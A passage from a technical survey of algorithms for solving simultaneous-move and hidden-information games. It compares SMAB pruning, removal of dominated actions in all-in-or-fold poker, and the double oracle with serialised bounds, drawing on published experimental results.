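|---|---|---|
| **A3** | 4 | ? |
| **A4** | 3 | ? |

The column player can hold the row player to at most 4 by always playing B2, so H is worth at most 4 and A1 is better than A2. The solver can therefore skip both cells in column B3, however large their subgames are. It needs both cells in column B2, because if it had solved only the cell containing the 4, the cell below could still be a 9, and H might then be worth more than 5.

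### Calculating the bounds for each cell

In a turn-taking game, alpha-beta can pass α and β straight down to the next position. In a matrix game, a cell affects the value of the table only in combination with other cells, so SMAB calculates a separate pair of bounds for each one. The lower bound for the cell in row a and column b is the solution of a linear program:

- α_ab = the largest possible value of Σ x_i·p_ib + x_0·α
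- subject to Σ x_i·p_ij + x_0·α ≥ o_aj for every column j other than b,
- x_0 + Σ x_i = 1, with no x below zero.

The sums again leave out row a. The extra weight x_0 is for an artificial row whose payoff is α in every column. This row represents the row player's option of choosing differently earlier in the game. If the value of the cell is α_ab or less, the mixture is at least as good as row a in every column, and the solver discards row a. If no mixture satisfies the constraints, the solver sets α_ab just below the lowest possible payoff, so the bound has no effect. A symmetric program, with an artificial column whose payoff is β in every row, gives the upper bound β_ab. If the value of the cell is β_ab or more, the solver discards column b.

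Suppose the first row of a table is (6, 2), the second is (4, ?), and the outside option is worth α = 3. Playing the first row with probability 1/3 and the outside option with probability 2/3 earns 6/3 + 2 = 4 in the first column, the same as the second row, and 2/3 + 2 ≈ 2.67 in the second column. No other mixture of the two that earns at least 4 in the first column earns more in the second. The solver can therefore discard the second row unless the missing value is above 2.67. Without the outside option, the threshold would be 2.

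Sometimes the two bounds cross, so that whatever the missing value is, the row, the column or both are dominated. With rows (4, 6) and (3, ?) and no outside options, the second row is dominated if the missing value is 6 or less, and the second column is dominated if it is 3 or more. SMAB then runs a faster search that determines only whether the value is above 6, and discards the column if it is and the row if it is not. In this small table that search is unnecessary, because the table is worth 4 in either case.

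After going through the cells, the solver finds the equilibrium of the remaining rows and columns. Saffidine and colleagues prove that a returned value between α and β is exact and that a value outside that range is a valid bound. The solver may have to solve up to two extra linear programs per cell, or 50 for a five-by-five table, whereas backward induction solves only one for the whole table.

The solver also doesn't compute a complete strategy for positions that follow discarded moves. If the opponent makes such a move, the player has to search the resulting subgame then, whereas full backward induction would already have solved it.

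### The order of the cells

An unexamined cell could still contain the highest possible payoff, so a row with several unexamined cells is hard to discard. The solver gets further by completing some rows and columns early. Saffidine and colleagues fill the table in L shapes, here for five moves per player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
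| **Row 2** | 6 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| **Row 3** | 7 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| **Row 4** | 8 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| **Row 5** | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

After nine cells the solver has a complete row and a complete column to compare others with. Going row by row, it would have only a complete row at that point, and no complete column until the 21st cell. In preliminary tests the solver pruned earlier and more often with the L-shaped order, though Saffidine and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

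The order of the moves also matters, because a strong move in the first row makes later rows easier to discard. The experiments used a simple fixed order. A solver could instead use the first results to decide which moves to examine next, since each move appears in several cells, but Saffidine and colleagues left this for future work.

### Fewer positions, but hardly any less time

The experiments used four to seven cards per player, and each player's goal was to win by any margin. The counts of 109 positions for four cards and 1,926 for five exactly match those obtained if the prizes appear from highest to lowest and the solver stops when the winner is certain or each player has one card left.

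Saffidine and colleagues also tried running fewer tests. A setting s tells the solver to skip the programs for α_ab and β_ab until at least s rows and s columns of the table are complete. These are the results for seven cards on a laptop:

| Method | Positions expanded | LP calls | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 2,578,710 | 2,578,710 | 247 |
| SMAB, s = 0 | 757,699 | 4,074,729 | 324 |
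| SMAB, s = 1 | 949,521 | 2,857,133 | 260 |
| SMAB, s = 2 | 1,380,564 | 2,498,366 | 242 |
| SMAB, s = 3 | 1,734,798 | 2,452,624 | 238 |
| SMAB, s = 4 | 1,881,065 | 2,583,307 | 253 |

With the most pruning, SMAB expands 71 per cent fewer positions than backward induction but takes 31 per cent longer. Every method spends about three quarters of its time solving linear programs (LPs), so the number of LP calls predicts the running time much better than the number of positions. At s = 0, SMAB makes more than five LP calls per position. The fastest setting, s = 3, expands a third fewer positions than backward induction but makes only 5 per cent fewer LP calls and takes 4 per cent less time.

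A test is worthwhile only if the subgame it might remove takes longer to solve than the test takes to run. Most positions are near the end of the game, where this is rarely true. When each player has two cards left, every cell leads to a forced last round, and the solver can get the result without search. Setting s to 3 turns the tests off in all tables with three or fewer moves per player, so the solver runs them only where each cell contains a larger subgame.

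SMAB's best setting saves 11 per cent of the time with five cards and with six, but only 4 per cent with seven. These figures don't support Saffidine and colleagues' statement that the running time seems to improve increasingly as the game gets larger. With four cards, SMAB is slower than backward induction at every setting. Hartmann (2013), in *From αβ to ABCD and SMAB*, a review of Saffidine's thesis, notes that the linear programs have a large overhead and that SMAB was faster than the alternatives on Goofspiel. Bošanský and colleagues call the improvement in time only marginal, which seems fair.

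Storing values would probably have saved far more on this game. With seven cards and a known order, there are 3,431 pairs of hands with cards left to play and at most 29 score differences in an undecided game, so there are fewer than 100,000 distinct positions, compared with the 757,699 positions SMAB expands at its best. A solver could combine storage with pruning, but some stored results would only be bounds, and it might have to search those positions again when a later comparison needed a more exact value.

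### The memory needed for the sequence form

Saffidine and colleagues also ran a solver based on the sequence form, which treats the whole game as one linear program. It used 8 MB of memory for four cards and 43 MB for five. With six cards, it passed 2 GB without finishing. Backward induction and SMAB, which both search depth first, used at most 60 MB, even with seven cards.

The sequence-form solver was also slow, taking 152 seconds to solve the five-card game that backward induction solved in 0.19 seconds. Much of that gap came from the software and hardware of the time. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) solved four-card Goofspiel with a random prize order in 0.7 seconds, using a commercial version of simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. That game can play out in 13,824 ways, close to the 14,400 for the five-card game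 with a known order.

The growth in size remains a problem for newer software. With five cards and a random order, the linear program has about 5.3 million sequences across both players. Simplex didn't finish within half an hour, though the barrier method, another standard algorithm, took 267 seconds. Zhang and Sandholm developed a way to compress the payoff matrix, which made some poker endgames more than 100 times smaller. The compression had no effect on Goofspiel, because its matrix is already almost all zeros.

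### Moves that are useless but not dominated

Even free dominance tests would leave SMAB with unnecessary work. Saffidine and colleagues illustrate this with a table in which no move is dominated:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The value is 3. The row player guarantees it by playing Middle, and the column player can prevent the row player from getting more by playing Centre. This pair of moves, which Saffidine and colleagues call the unique equilibrium, is unique only among pure strategies, since the column player can also mix Left and Right equally and hold every row to 3. Middle is the row player's only optimal strategy, because Top and Bottom earn only 1 against Centre and any strategy that uses them guarantees less than 3.

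Top and Bottom appear in no equilibrium, but the dominance test can't remove them because Top earns 6 against Left, more than any other row does, and Bottom earns 6 against Right. Without bounds found earlier in the game, SMAB has to find the exact value of all nine cells.

The five cells in the Middle row and the Centre column are enough to prove that the value is 3, because the two players' guarantees would hold whatever numbers the four corner cells contained. To benefit from this, a solver has to find the useful moves first instead of eliminating the useless ones. A faster algorithm by Bošanský and colleagues does this by starting with one move per player and adding others only as best responses.

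## All-in-or-fold poker: removing dominated actions before solving

SMAB looks for dominated moves during the search, when many entries are still unknown, and must repeat its tests at every position. A solver can also remove dominated moves before it starts, which leaves a smaller game to solve. This is an old technique for games written as a single payoff table. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) extends it to game trees with hidden information and tests it on a short form of poker in which each player either bets everything or folds.

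### Removing strategies from a table

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, earns more against everything the opponent can do. It is *weakly dominated* if the other strategy never earns less and sometimes earns more. Removing one player's dominated strategies may make some of the opponent's dominated too, so the solver repeats the removal until it finds nothing more to remove.

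Removing strictly dominated strategies leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Removing weakly dominated ones never creates a new equilibrium and always leaves at least one, but it can eliminate others. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, adds a fourth move, Q, to rock, paper, scissors. For the row player, Q pays the same as rock, except that it loses to the opponent's Q, while rock draws against it. Rock therefore weakly dominates Q, but the row player can still guarantee the value of 0 by mixing paper, scissors and Q equally. A solver that removes Q loses this equilibrium but still finds the usual one.

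The order of removal matters only for weak dominance. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give this example, in which each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Left dominates both other columns. If the solver removes Middle first, Up weakly dominates Down. If it removes Right first, Down weakly dominates Up. If it removes both columns before comparing the rows, the rows are equal and both stay. Removing columns can undo weak dominance, which may depend on a single column, but not strict dominance, which holds in every column.

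To test a row a for strict dominance, Conitzer and Sandholm first add a constant to make all the payoffs positive, and then solve one linear program, with sums over the other rows:

- minimise Σ p_i
- subject to Σ p_i·A_ij ≥ A_aj for every column j, with no p_i below zero.

Row a is strictly dominated exactly when the minimum is below 1, because the solver can then give the leftover probability to any row, and the resulting mixture beats row a in every column. In the earlier example with rows (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), adding 1 to each payoff gives (11, 1), (1, 11) and (5, 5). Weights of 5/12 on each of the first two rows match the third and add up to 5/6, so the third row is strictly dominated.

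Repeated strict elimination therefore takes polynomial time. For weak dominance, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of removal eliminates a given strategy, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. In zero-sum games, however, this question can be answered in polynomial time, according to *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (2009). A solver that computes only one equilibrium doesn't need to answer it, because every order of removal leaves at least one equilibrium.

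### Why removing a strategy may not shrink the tree

In a game tree, a strategy is a complete plan, and different plans share the same actions. Suppose a player receives one of two hands with equal probability and either bets or passes. The opponent can't see the hand and plays Left or Right. Passing pays 0. Betting with the first hand pays −1 against Left and 3 against Right, and betting with the second pays 3 against Left and −1 against Right. The four plans earn, on average:

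| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet with both hands** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bet with the first only** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Bet with the second only** | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Pass with both hands** | 0 | 0 |

Passing with both hands is strictly dominated, but the solver can't delete either pass from the tree, because passing with the first hand is part of the best plan against Left and passing with the second is part of the best plan against Right. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, constructs a zero-sum game in which some strategies are strictly dominated although no action is even weakly dominated.

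Listing the plans is also impractical, because a player with 169 possible hands and two actions for each has 2^169 plans, or about 7.5 × 10^50. Conitzer and Sandholm studied games of this type, in which each player learns something private and then acts once. A linear program can test whether some mixture dominates a given plan without listing all the others, but repeated elimination can take an exponential number of rounds, as in their example with three players who have three actions each.

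### When an action is dominated

To shrink the tree, a solver has to remove an *action* at an information set, along with everything that follows it. Ganzfried considers several definitions of a dominated action and chooses one.

The simplest test compares endings. Action b dominates action a if every ending after b pays more than every ending after a. This is quick to check, and Ganzfried's 2019 paper relied on it to conclude that dominated actions are "essentially meaningless" in most realistic games. The later paper rejects the definition as too strict. In its counterexample, a coin toss that the first player cannot see decides whether action 1 pays −100 or 100, while action 2 always pays −50. (The second player also moves, but has one clearly better reply in each case, and these payoffs assume that reply.) Action 1 pays 0 on average and is always the better choice, but the test doesn't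 remove action 2 because one of action 1's endings pays less than −50.

Another candidate definition compares whole strategies. Action a would be strictly dominated if some strategy that avoids it earned more than every strategy that uses it, whatever the opponent does. This definition fails when the opponent can keep the game from reaching the information set where a is available. All the player's strategies then earn the same, so none is strictly better, even if a is a terrible choice when the game does reach that set.

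Ganzfried's definition therefore considers only play that leads to the information set. Action a is strictly dominated if, among the player's strategies that play toward the information set, one that avoids a there earns more than every one that plays a, against all opponents who do nothing to prevent the game from reaching it. Weak dominance allows ties against some of these opponents. Gibson's earlier definition is similar but counts only the payoff from the information set onward.

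### Testing an action with a linear program

Suppose a solver wants to know whether action c is dominated by a mixture of the other actions at the same information set. Let p_a be the probability of action a in that mixture, and let y be the opponent's strategy, written as sequence weights. Write u_a(y) for the part of the expected payoff that comes through this information set if the player chooses a there, and r(y) for the probability of reaching it if the player heads for it. The problem is then:

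- maximise ε
- subject to Σ p_a·u_a(y) − u_c(y) ≥ ε·r(y) for every opponent strategy y,
- Σ p_a = 1, with no p_a below zero.

Action c is strictly dominated exactly when ε can be positive. If an opponent's strategy prevents the game from reaching the information set, both sides of the first constraint are 0, so that strategy doesn't affect the result.

The first constraint covers exponentially many pure strategies, but for fixed p and ε it only requires that the minimum of a linear function of y be at least zero. Because the sequence weights also satisfy linear constraints, Ganzfried can use linear programming duality to replace the first constraint with inequalities whose number grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

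For weak dominance, the solver sets ε to 0 and maximises the mixture's gain against an opponent who picks uniformly at every information set. Because this opponent plays every pure strategy with positive probability, the gain is positive exactly when the mixture never does worse than c and does better against at least one strategy.

The test works in two-player games, zero-sum or general-sum, in which neither player forgets what they knew or did. It applies only at information sets after which the player whose action is being tested has no more decisions, though the opponent may still have some.

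### All in or fold

Two-player all-in-or-fold hold'em meets this condition because each player acts at most once. Before seeing any cards, the first player puts in a small blind of 100 chips and the second puts in a big blind of 200. Each then receives two private cards. The first player folds or bets everything, and if the first bets, the second calls or folds. After a call, the dealer turns up five shared cards and the better hand wins. Only the ranks of the private cards and whether their suits match affect the decision, so each player has 169 different hands: 13 pairs, 78 suited combinations and 78 unsuited ones.

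Suppose both players start with 1,600 chips, or eight big blinds. The first player loses 100 by folding and wins 200 by going all in if the second player folds. If the second player calls, a hand that wins with probability q earns 1,600(2q − 1) on average, counting a tie as half a win. The second player can respond differently with each hand, so the first player's worst-case payoff from going all in is the average, over all opposing hands, of the lower of 200 and the payoff after a call. If this average is above −100, going all in strictly dominates folding.

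By this standard, the first player should always go all in with 85 of the 169 hands. The first round doesn't rule out going all in with any hand, because even the worst hand wins 200 that way against an opponent who always folds.

The second player should call when the probability of winning is above 43.75 per cent, since 1,600(2 × 0.4375 − 1) = −200, the same result as folding. If the first player could go all in only with a pair of aces, the second player would be right to fold every hand except aces. Once the first player must go all in with at least those 85 hands, the second player's best action is settled for 96 hands. Another round of elimination removes no further actions for either player.

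With smaller stacks, more rounds have an effect and fewer hands stay undecided:

| Stack in big blinds | Chance of winning needed to call | Rounds that remove actions | First player's undecided hands | Second player's undecided hands | Share of all hands decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 4 | 13 | 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 45 | 40 | 75% |
| 8 | 43.75% | 1 | 84 | 73 | 54% |

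With five big blinds, the first round removes 108 actions for the first player and 115 for the second, and the next three rounds together remove 30 more. For example, the second player's call with an unsuited 7 and 2 is dominated in the first round. The first player's all-in bet with the same hand is dominated only in the second round, once the second player can no longer fold many better hands.

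Comparing endings would remove no actions with stacks of eight big blinds. Even folding a pair of aces would remain, because folding loses only 100 chips, while going all in can lose 1,600.

Dominance determines whether to go all-in or fold with most hands when the blinds are large compared with the stacks, because the choice then depends less on the opponent's strategy. Americas Cardroom, a poker site that offers this game, starts players with eight or ten big blinds. At eight, dominance determines the action for only about half the hands, and Ganzfried gives no figures for ten.

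### How much the removal saves

This game can be solved without using dominance. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, had already used the sequence form to solve the same type of all-in-or-fold hand exactly for many stack sizes. Each player has only 339 sequences, two for each hand plus the empty one. They found no case in which more than one hand required randomizing between going all-in and folding. With equal stacks of about 6.7 big blinds, for instance, the first player has to randomize only with an unsuited 8 and 6. Most of the hands that dominance leaves undecided are therefore played with a single action in equilibrium.

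Testing every action can take longer than solving the game. With two players and two actions for each of 169 hands, one scan for strict dominance requires up to 676 linear programs, each about as large as the one that solves the whole game, unless the solver uses a shortcut such as the averages above. Ganzfried gives no running times for the two-player experiment and acknowledges that a linear program can solve the full game directly. Removing dominated actions could help more with three or more players, where that method is unavailable, and a later three-player experiment supports this.

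Miltersen and Sørensen made a much larger reduction by ruling out every bet except all-in. Smaller bets can be useful and aren't dominated, so the researchers had to bound the loss from removing them. In a tournament with 8,000 total chips and blinds of 300 and 600, their strategy's probability of winning is within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible strategy's when all bets are allowed.

Dominance also misses many actions that no equilibrium uses, which Ganzfried's 2019 paper calls *mistakes*. It counted them in random zero-sum tables with payoffs between −1 and 1. These are the averages for one player:

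| Moves per player | Moves removed by repeated dominance | Moves in no equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.73 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 9.74 |
| 50 | 0 | 24.85 |

In the larger tables, about half the moves appear in no equilibrium, and checking for dominance identifies almost none of them. Random tables are probably an unfavourable test, because they lack the structure that makes dominance effective in short-stacked poker. But a solver can't simply remove every move that appears in no equilibrium, because it has to solve the game to identify them. It first computes the value of the game and then finds the highest probability that any optimal strategy gives each move.

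### When the player acts again

Nobody has shown whether a solver can find all dominated actions in polynomial time when the player may act again later. The solver must then compare a strategy that avoids the action with every strategy that uses it, including all the choices the player might make afterwards. The payoff contains products of those later choices and the opponent's strategy, both unknown, which a linear program cannot handle. Ganzfried lists this case as open, along with games that have more than two players or imperfect recall.

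Removing dominated actions affects play even in Kuhn poker, which has three cards (jack, queen and king) and one round of betting. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. The first player bets another chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player may bet, and the first player then calls or folds. Calling with the jack and folding the king are dominated. Once these actions are removed, betting with the queen is a mistake for the first player. The second player folds the jack and calls with the king, so the bet wins one chip or loses two, an average loss of 1/2 chip.

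Gibson points out that with the queen, the first player does better to check and then call a bet with probability 2/3 than to bet. Against the jack, this wins one chip on average whether the jack bets or checks. Against the king, it loses at most 5/3 on average. The overall average loss is therefore at most 1/3, so betting with the queen is strictly dominated. The proof requires choosing the right mixture for a later decision. If the first player always calls after checking, the average loss can be as high as 1/2, the same as for betting, and with always folding it can be as high as 1. Ganzfried's linear program mixes actions only at the information set it is testing, so it doesn't cover this case. In a game like Goofspiel, where both players act in every round, it would apply only near the end.

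The Gambit software used to offer a tool for removing dominated actions from a tree. An older page of its manual, *Investigating dominated strategies and actions*, defines a strictly dominated action as one that is always worse than another "regardless of beliefs at the information set". When Ganzfried tried the tool on the coin-toss example, it removed the second player's two bad replies but not the first player's action 2. The definition probably explains this, because a player certain that the coin had landed badly would prefer −50 to −100, even though the rules fix the odds at one half.

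The developers removed the tool from the graphical interface in January 2026 because it used a "non-standard formulation of dominance", according to the change log on Gambit's *Install* page. Gambit's current manual page, *Investigating dominated strategies*, describes only how to remove strategies from a table, and the table for all-in-or-fold hold'em would need 2^169 rows.

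## Five games compared: adding moves only when needed and bounding positions by turn-taking search

Dominance tests eliminate bad moves, but they miss many moves that no equilibrium uses. In 2013, Bošanský and colleagues published a solver that starts with one move per player at each position and adds others only when they improve on the current solution. It also searches turn-taking versions of the game, which need no linear programs, to bound a position's value before solving it. In 2016, Bošanský and colleagues tested these two ideas separately and together on five kinds of game. In some games the combination was thousands of times faster than plain backward induction, but it was slower in games with independent random payoffs.

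### Letting one player see the other's move

A *serialised game* is a simultaneous-move game altered so that one player moves first at every stage and the other sees the move before replying. Seeing the opponent's move can't hurt, so the value of the serialised game is a bound on the value of the original. For a single table A with value v, the bounds are:

p = max over i of (min over j of A_ij) ≤ v ≤ min over j of (max over i of A_ij) = o

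Here p is the value when the row player moves first, and o is the value when the column player does.

In the simultaneous game, the row player can always play the row whose lowest entry is p and earn at least p, whatever the column player does. Since v is the most the row player can guarantee, v is at least p. Similarly, the column player can always play the column whose highest entry is o, so v is at most o.

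In this example from the 2016 article, the two bounds are equal:

| | Left | Right | Lowest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Down** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Highest in column** | 3 | 4 | |

If the row player moves first, they choose Down and get 3, and if the column player moves first, they choose Left and concede 3. Both bounds are therefore 3, so the value is 3 and the solver doesn't need a linear program (LP) to find it. Down and Left form a pure equilibrium, and the bounds are equal exactly when a table has one. In matching pennies the bounds are 0 and 1, the lowest and highest payoffs, so they don't narrow the range of possible values.

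The argument extends to several stages by working backward from the end. Replacing each subgame's value with a lower bound can't raise the value of the current table, and neither can making the row player move first. Having the row player move first at every stage therefore gives a lower bound on the value of the whole game, and having the column player move first gives an upper bound. Both versions are turn-taking games, so alpha-beta can solve them.

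Equal bounds at one position can make it unnecessary to solve the positions below it, even those that require mixing. Suppose Down and Right lead to t, a round of matching pennies that pays the row player 4 for a match and 2 otherwise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 0 |
| **Down** | 2 | t |

The true value of t is 3, and its bounds are 2 and 4. The row player can still guarantee 2 by playing Down, and the column player can keep the row player from getting more than 2 by playing Left. The whole game is therefore worth 2, and the solver does not need to find the value of t.

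This shortcut can make the strategy weaker after an opponent's mistake. Where the bounds agree, the solver keeps each player's pure strategy from the serialised game in which that player moved first. In t, the row player's strategy always shows the same side of the coin and guarantees only 2. If the column player mistakenly goes Right, a row player using this strategy may gain nothing from the mistake, while one who mixes both sides equally gets 3. The solver therefore doesn't always find a subgame-perfect strategy, unlike full backward induction.

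### Solving a table with few moves

The *double oracle* solves a matrix game without necessarily filling in the whole table:

1. Allow each player a single move.
2. Solve the table that contains only the allowed moves.
3. For each player, look through all the moves, allowed or not, for a best response to the opponent's current strategy.
4. If neither best response improves on the current result, stop. Otherwise, allow these moves too and return to step 2.

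The best responses also bound the value of the full table. If the row player's best response earns 5, the column player's current strategy never concedes more than 5, so the value is at most 5. The column player's best response gives a lower bound in the same way. When the two bounds are equal, the current strategies are an equilibrium of the full table.

As an example, add a poor fourth move, Dud, to rock, paper, scissors. Dud loses to the three ordinary moves and draws against itself:

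| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Dud** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If both players start with only rock, the best response is paper, so the solver adds paper for both. With rock and paper allowed, both players choose paper, and the best response is scissors, so the solver adds scissors. With all three moves allowed, each player mixes them equally. Against this mix, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 and Dud earns −1. No move earns more than 0, so the solver stops after three rounds.

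The solver never needs the cell in which both players choose Dud, because neither player's current strategy ever includes Dud. The other six cells involving Dud matter only for showing that it isn't a best response, and bounds may be enough for that. Suppose each cell stands for a subgame, and serialised searches show that the row player's Dud is worth at most −0.8 against rock, −0.6 against paper and 0.5 against scissors. Against an equal mixture, Dud earns at most −0.3, less than the 0 available from the other moves. The solver can therefore reject Dud without computing any of the three exact values.

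The algorithm makes this comparison one cell at a time. Even if Dud earned its upper bounds against paper and scissors, it would need 0.1 against rock to average 0, but its upper bound there is −0.8. These bounds also rule out Dud in the first two rounds if the solver examines it last. With similar bounds for the column player, only nine of the 16 subgames need exact values.

On the earlier three-by-three table, where SMAB's dominance tests failed, a double oracle that starts with Middle and Centre stops after one round. The serialised bounds are both 3, so they would also establish that the table's value is 3.

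### Combining the two

The combined solver begins with two alpha-beta searches of the whole game, one for each order of moving. If both searches return the same value, the solver stops. Otherwise, it runs the double oracle on the opening table. To value a cell, it searches both serialised versions of the subgame there and calls itself on that subgame only if the bounds differ.

If the game has a pure equilibrium at every position and the solver tries the best moves first, the two opening searches are enough to solve it. They visit on the order of (mn)^(d/2) positions, where m and n are the players' numbers of moves and d is the number of stages. With five moves each and ten stages, they visit about ten million positions and solve no linear programs, while plain backward induction solves four trillion.

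In the worst case, the alpha-beta searches prune nothing and the double oracle adds every move, one player at a time. Bošanský and colleagues showed in 2013 that the solver may then need up to m + n linear programs per position, where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. Plain backward induction needs only one, so with five moves each, the solver may need up to ten times as many.

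### The five games

Bošanský and colleagues compared four solvers in 2016: plain backward induction, backward induction with serialised bounds, backward induction with the double oracle, and the combination. None of them used knowledge of a particular game, such as which moves are usually good. The five test games were:

- **Goofspiel**, with the prize order known or random, played either for points or for the win.
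- **Pursuit on a grid.** One player controls an evader and the other controls two pursuers. All three pieces move at once, so the pursuing player has up to 16 moves. The pursuers win if one of them lands on the evader or meets it while crossing the same edge in the opposite direction. The evader wins by surviving a fixed number of moves.
- **Oshi-Zumo.** Each player has N coins, and a wrestler stands in the middle of a row of 2K + 1 squares. In each round both players bid coins at the same time, and both lose what they bid. The higher bid pushes the wrestler one square toward the other player, and equal bids leave it in place. Players must bid at least a fixed minimum while they have coins. The game ends when the wrestler leaves the row or both players run out of coins. The player on whose side it ends up loses, and the middle square is a draw. In another version, the payoff is the wrestler's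 distance from the middle.
- **Tron.** Both players move to an adjacent square of a grid in every round and leave a wall on the square they came from. A player who hits a wall, the edge or the opponent crashes. The survivor wins, and if both crash in the same round the game is a draw.
- **Random games**, with four or five moves per player at every stage. In one version, every ending has an independent random payoff between 0 and 1. In the other, each pair of moves is worth −1, 0 or 1, and the payoff is the total along the path. Payoffs in nearby endings are then correlated, so some moves tend to be good and others bad.

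The next table shows how many positions each solver evaluated and how long it took. Goofspiel has a known prize order, Oshi-Zumo has nine squares, and the random game has correlated payoffs, four moves per player and seven stages.

| Game | Plain backward induction | Serialised bounds only | Double oracle only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goofspiel, 7 cards, for the win** | 32 million; over 2.5 hours | 198,986; under 4 min | over 6 million; almost 30 min | 79,105; under 3 min |
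| **Goofspiel, 7 cards, for points** | 32 million; over 2.5 hours | over 2 million; 32 min | slightly slower than for the win | over 300,000; under 13 min |
| **Pursuit, 5 × 5 grid, 6 moves** | over 49 million; over 13 hours | 42,001; 9.7 min | under 2 million; 9.1 min | 6,692; under 3 min |
| **Oshi-Zumo, 13 coins, for the win** | 15 million; almost 2 hours | opening position only; 1.5 s | 2.8 million; 17 min | opening position only; 1.5 s |
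| **Tron, 6 × 6 grid** | about 30 min | 0.6 s | 3.9 min | 0.6 s |
| **Random game** | 18 million; almost 3.5 hours | over 10 million; almost 3 hours | 12 million; slower than plain | 2 million; just over 80 min |

The position counts make the savings look larger than they are because they exclude the positions that alpha-beta visits in the serialised games. In the pursuit game, serialised bounds reduce the count by a factor of more than 1,000 but the time by a factor of only about 80. The double oracle alone is slightly faster, although it evaluates over 40 times as many positions.

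### Where the games require mixing

The results depend largely on how many positions require mixed strategies and where in the tree they are. Bošanský and colleagues counted these positions in smaller versions of each game, using the equilibrium that backward induction returned:

| Game | Positions | Positions with mixing | Where mixing occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins, 7 squares** | 258,060 | 30 (0.01%) | Stages 2 to 5 of 10 |
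| **Tron, 5 × 6 grid** | 354,218 | 462 (0.1%) | Between stages 3 and 11 of 14 |
| **Goofspiel, 5 cards, known order** | 18,426 | 321 (1.7%) | Every stage except the last |
| **Pursuit, 4 × 4 grid, 5 moves** | 257,713 | 7,797 (3.0%) | Stages 3 to 5 of 5, mostly the last |
| **Random game, 4 moves, 5 stages** | 69,905 | 49,116 (70%) | Every stage |

When a position requires mixed strategies, its two serialised bounds differ, and the gap can spread to the positions above it. Oshi-Zumo has few such positions, and they are near the start, so alpha-beta can solve the large subgames below them. With nine squares and fewer than 15 coins per player, the game has a pure equilibrium, and the two initial alpha-beta searches solve it.

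With 15 or more coins, the game no longer has a pure equilibrium, and the solving time rises sharply. With 18 coins, when the payoff depends only on who wins, solving takes 50 minutes with serialised bounds alone and 64 with the combination. When the payoff is the wrestler's distance from the middle, it takes 191 minutes with the bounds alone and 172 with the combination. The double oracle adds little because alpha-beta already provides most of the speedup.

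In Tron, randomizing matters when the players meet in the middle of the board and compete for space. Once they separate, each only has to fill the remaining squares in the best order, which requires no randomness. The smaller boards all have pure equilibria, so the double oracle does not help there. A 9 × 9 board still took almost two days because the number of possible paths grows quickly.

In the pursuit game, players need mixed strategies mostly at the end, when the pursuers have to coordinate to trap the evader. Serialised bounds can settle positions that are clearly won or lost, but gaps between the bounds at the end of the game can spread upward through the close positions. The double oracle helps with close positions because many of the pursuing player's moves lead to the same result, so the solver doesn't have to examine them all. Each technique alone makes the solver about 80 times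 faster, and together they make it more than 250 times faster.

In Goofspiel, the share of positions with mixing falls from 32 per cent in the second round to 7 per cent in the fourth. The bounds often agree when the players only want to win, because many different scores lead to the same result, but a difference of a single point stops them from agreeing when the players play for points. Serialised bounds alone then require ten times as many positions, and the double oracle becomes more useful.

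### Independent random payoffs

Plain backward induction is usually the fastest solver when every ending has an independent random payoff between 0 and 1. The other solvers evaluate somewhat fewer positions, but their extra searches and repeated linear programs take more time than they save. In the 2013 experiments, the solver combining both techniques evaluated fewer than half the positions on large instances but took more than 40 per cent longer than plain backward induction.

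The serialised bounds are of little use in these games because few of the last-stage tables have a pure equilibrium. In a four-by-four table, an entry is a pure equilibrium if it is lower than the other three in its row and higher than the other three in its column. The entry and these six others can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 equally likely ways, of which 3! × 3! = 36 meet this condition. The probability is therefore 1/140 per entry. A table with no ties can have at most one such entry, so the probability for the whole table is 16/140, or 11 per cent. The other 89 per cent of tables need a linear program, and the gaps in their bounds then affect the earlier stages.

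Games with independent payoffs of exactly 0 or 1 are easier to solve because ties are common. Bošanský and colleagues found that the combination evaluated fewer than 27 per cent of the positions in these games and took less than 83 per cent of the plain solver's time. When payoffs are correlated, a good move tends to be good against most replies, and the combination is about 2.6 times as fast as plain backward induction. Real games probably resemble games with correlated payoffs more than those with independent payoffs.

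### Comparison with a solver that stores positions

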